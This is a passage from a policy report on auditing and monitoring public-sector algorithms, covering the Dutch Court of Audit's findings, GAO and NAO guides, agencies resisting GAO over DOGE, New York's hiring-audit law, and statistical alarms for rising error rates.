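| National audit office | Does not answer to the agency | A legal right to records | Can report a refusal to parliament, but can't switch a system off |
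| Hired auditor | The client chooses and pays | Whatever the client allows | Only what the contract gives |
| Journalist, academic or campaign group | Independent of the agency, but may have a cause or a story to promote | Public documents and services, unless the agency or a court grants more | Publicity or a lawsuit |

A client can also withhold a hired auditor's report. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, audited the child-welfare model in the table, which scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country, and delivered its report in March 2020. Nobody released that report or a later Eticas audit of a national job-matching system. Eticas stands to benefit from the paper's main recommendation, that funders should require independent evaluations, but it has little to gain from admitting that its own reports went unread.

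Outside auditors working without the government's invitation can publish what they like, but they may not get access to the system. Amnesty International tried to audit a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across government databases. The authorities refused it access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

When the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, began examining algorithms, the government had no agreed criteria for judging them. The auditors wrote their own for *Understanding algorithms* (2021), in consultation with government organisations. Their framework covers governance, the data and model, privacy, and IT controls such as limits on who can log in.

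The Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine algorithms in use by the Dutch government against a set of basic requirements. It chose them for their impact on people and businesses, their risk, and their spread across different fields of government (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Three met all the requirements: one that decides whether someone is medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments. The other six failed, for reasons set out in the Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

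| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents are likely | Nobody checked it for bias |
| Migration directorate | Check whether a foreign national has already registered | No agreement with the contractor on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judge the quality of passport photographs | The same, and the office could not verify the results itself |
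| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Award COVID-19 support to businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

The auditors deliberately looked for risky systems, so their two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. A failure also doesn't prove that anyone received a wrong decision. The police, for example, had no way of knowing whether their forecasts were fair. Half of the failures were unrelated to the quality of the model. Weak IT controls still matter to claimants, because someone who gets into a fraud-screening system unnoticed could add or remove flags for personal reasons.

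The minister responsible for digitisation promised to act at once, but the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying". They also warned against switching systems off without a plan. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

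In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found that central government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them and had listed only 5% in the public register. The Court also pointed out that organisations have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because that classification brings strict requirements under the EU's AI Act.

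The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) audited iTrechter, police software that searches sensor data, such as number-plate readings from motorway cameras, for patterns of suspicious behaviour. It checked the software for 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each pattern in advance, and no pattern may run for longer than a year. But the police had never carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires, and they had been planning for five years to replace the outdated software.

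The motorway team that the auditors studied also didn't record what its alerts led to, so it couldn't say how many of them officers had followed up or how many of those had uncovered a crime. A system can therefore do well on most of a long list of controls while nobody knows whether it works. An auditor of tool A should ask for its results before the paperwork. Dutch auditors are still finding weaknesses in other systems, and the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) calls for improvements to the algorithm Customs uses in export checks.

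### American and British guides

GAO published a framework for auditing AI in June 2021 and still refers agencies to it. The framework groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and lists questions and procedures for each practice. It also states that outside assessors should get test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code.

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is for the committees that oversee risk and audit in British public bodies. It suggests questions for managers, such as how they will decide to stop, expand or redesign a pilot, and warns of pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls". A committee member with an hour to question a manager would find it more useful than GAO's framework, but it has no audit procedures, so an auditor with three months would need GAO's.

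Neither guide gives a numerical threshold for failure. GAO tells agencies to decide how much change in a system's performance is acceptable, then has the auditor judge whether that range suits the risk. Every procedure in GAO's section on monitoring involves collecting documents, reviewing them or interviewing staff, so an auditor could complete them all without running the system.

### When agencies withhold the records

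GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, but that doesn't guarantee it gets them. From March 2025 to September 2026, it tried to find out which systems at six agencies staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) could access, and whether they followed security rules. President Trump had created DOGE in January 2025 to modernise federal technology and ordered agencies to give it full access to their unclassified systems.

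Four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some containing personal data. GAO could not determine how much access the teams had because the agencies supplied only part of the information (*DOGE*, 2026). The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not respond to the questions about access.

Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports the reasons the other agencies gave. Three cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed GAO's authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained of an undue burden. GAO replied that these objections did not reduce its right to the records, and that it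 had routinely obtained similar ones before.

This audit concerned data security on a bitterly partisan subject, and agencies may well cooperate more when the subject is a benefits tool. VA, for example, took part in GAO's review of AI purchases. But VA also runs almost half of the federal uses classed as high-impact, so its silence here is a bad sign for GAO's ability to check them. The Small Business Administration accepted all six recommendations that its own inspector general made about AI that same month, which suggests that an inspector general may sometimes get more cooperation than a more independent auditor.

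Even a completed audit may change little. In April 2026 GAO made six recommendations to the Treasury bureau that runs federal payments, after finding weaknesses in how the bureau controlled DOGE's access. By September the bureau had carried out none of them.

To deter agencies from refusing auditors access to records, a practice guide could require each agency to keep its test files and logs where its inspector general can read them without asking the programme. If the agency withheld records from an auditor with a right to see them, the tool's approval would lapse.

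### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search by 155 students for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. One test is whether the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, so if two employers use the same product, only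 one might need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The published results also look too good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.80, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would score below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. That may be rational, since fines under the law could reach about $547,500 a year, while a published bad result could help someone win a larger discrimination case.

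The city's weak enforcement made it even safer for employers to stay silent. The state comptroller examined that enforcement in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

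The comparison with government AI has limits. The law covers city agencies only as employers, not when they use AI for benefits or policing. The students studied firms that recruit Cornell graduates, only months after the law took effect. Federal agencies also have to list their AI uses, so outsiders can at least see that most tools exist. But M-25-21's "principal basis" test gives agencies much the same freedom that employers have under the law to decide that a tool isn't covered. Any rule that requires audits of government AI would need a public register of every tool an agency has decided isn't covered, and a regulator who can recognize a bad audit.

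### Watching the tool between audits

Some monitoring of tool A takes almost no extra work, because investigators already check every claim it flags. In a normal month they would find about 75 frauds among 200 flagged claims. Fewer than 55 would be hard to explain by chance, and might mean that fraudsters had learned to avoid being flagged.

Missed fraud is harder to track. If the agency randomly selected the unflagged claims for its 600 reserved investigations, it would find about seven frauds a year. If the tool became no better than chance, that number would rise to about 12, which is too small a difference to rely on.

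GAO distinguishes two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the cases that reach a system, as when a recession brings in claimants who have never applied before. Model drift is a change in the relationship between a system's inputs and its predictions, which can leave the model applying a pattern that no longer holds. Staff can spot some data drift before they know any outcomes, by comparing this month's claims with last year's and counting the flags. Tool A flags about 46 claims a week, so a week with 70 is worth investigating. Counting flags would also expose an update that had added ten points to every score.

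How often a system needs checking depends on how quickly conditions change and how much harm an error does. GAO says, for example, that software for detecting phishing emails needs more frequent monitoring than software for recognising objects, because criminals change their methods and objects mostly stay the same.

### An alarm for rising errors

Many systems produce decisions that nobody would otherwise check. Suppose the agency also uses software to calculate how much each family should receive. Each week, specialists recheck 200 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the software's answer. They normally find 10 errors (5%), but by chance they might find 7 one week and 14 the next.

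The standard deviation measures how much the weekly error rate varies by chance:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.0154, or 1.54 percentage points

A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, which here is 5% + 3 × 1.54%, or about 9.6%. Nineteen errors are only 9.5%, so the alarm goes off at 20. If nothing has changed, that should happen by chance about once in seven years.

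If the true error rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would go off in just over half of all weeks, so the agency would probably know within two weeks. A rise to 7% would mean 2,000 more wrong decisions a year, but it would set off the alarm in only about one week in 14. To catch smaller rises, the agency can also add up the results for each quarter. With 2,600 decisions, the limit falls to about 6.3%, and if the true rate were 7%, the measured rate would exceed that limit about nine times out of ten.

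Both alarms miss rare harms. Suppose the software pays nothing to 40 residents of a homeless shelter because they share an address. The specialists recheck about a tenth of all decisions, so they would see about four of these cases over a year. In a week when one appeared, the error count might rise from ten to eleven. The error rate also treats a family that receives nothing the same as one underpaid by a dollar.

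The agency should count serious errors separately and investigate after the first one. It can also recheck extra cases of the kinds most likely to go badly wrong, such as awards of zero and claims from shared addresses.

### Complaints, appeals and incidents

An adviser at the shelter would hear about the missing payments within days, long before the specialists saw a pattern. The agency can use what people like this know only if their complaints reach the team that monitors the software. It should test whether they do by making calls itself and checking where they end up, as New York's comptroller did.

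Appeals are useful because someone has already looked into the facts. Staff should record why each appeal succeeded and which version of the software made the decision, so that they notice when several appeals succeed for the same reason. But a low number of appeals doesn't show that a system is accurate. Michigan later reversed most of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone, although nobody had appealed them. People may not appeal because they don't understand the decision letter, are afraid of the agency, or don't know that software was involved.

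When staff confirm a serious error, they should write an incident report that covers the harm, the cause, the software version and the repair. They also need to search the logs for everyone else the fault affected. If one shelter resident complains about a fault that affected 40, the agency should find the other 39 without waiting for them to call. The report should go to an official, who has two working days to decide whether to suspend the software and must record the reason for the decision.

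### Retesting after a change

M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for retesting after a significant modification. The contract can cover changes the vendor makes, but a change by the agency, such as a redesigned claim form, can make earlier test results just as misleading even if the model stays the same.

Small changes are easy to approve one at a time, even when they add up to a large one. The agency should therefore compare each proposed version, and how staff will use it, with what the deputy head approved, rather than with the most recent version and its use. A retest can focus on what changed. For a new claim form, staff might process a few hundred claims using both the old and new forms and investigate only those where the results differ.

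A new version may also have a different normal error rate, so staff must recalculate the alarm, and they may be tempted to use the change to hide a decline in performance. If they replaced the 5% with the latest average every quarter, a gradual rise to 7% would become the new normal, and the weekly limit would rise from 9.6% to 12.4%. The normal rate should change only after a retest and with the signature of the official who accepted the risk.
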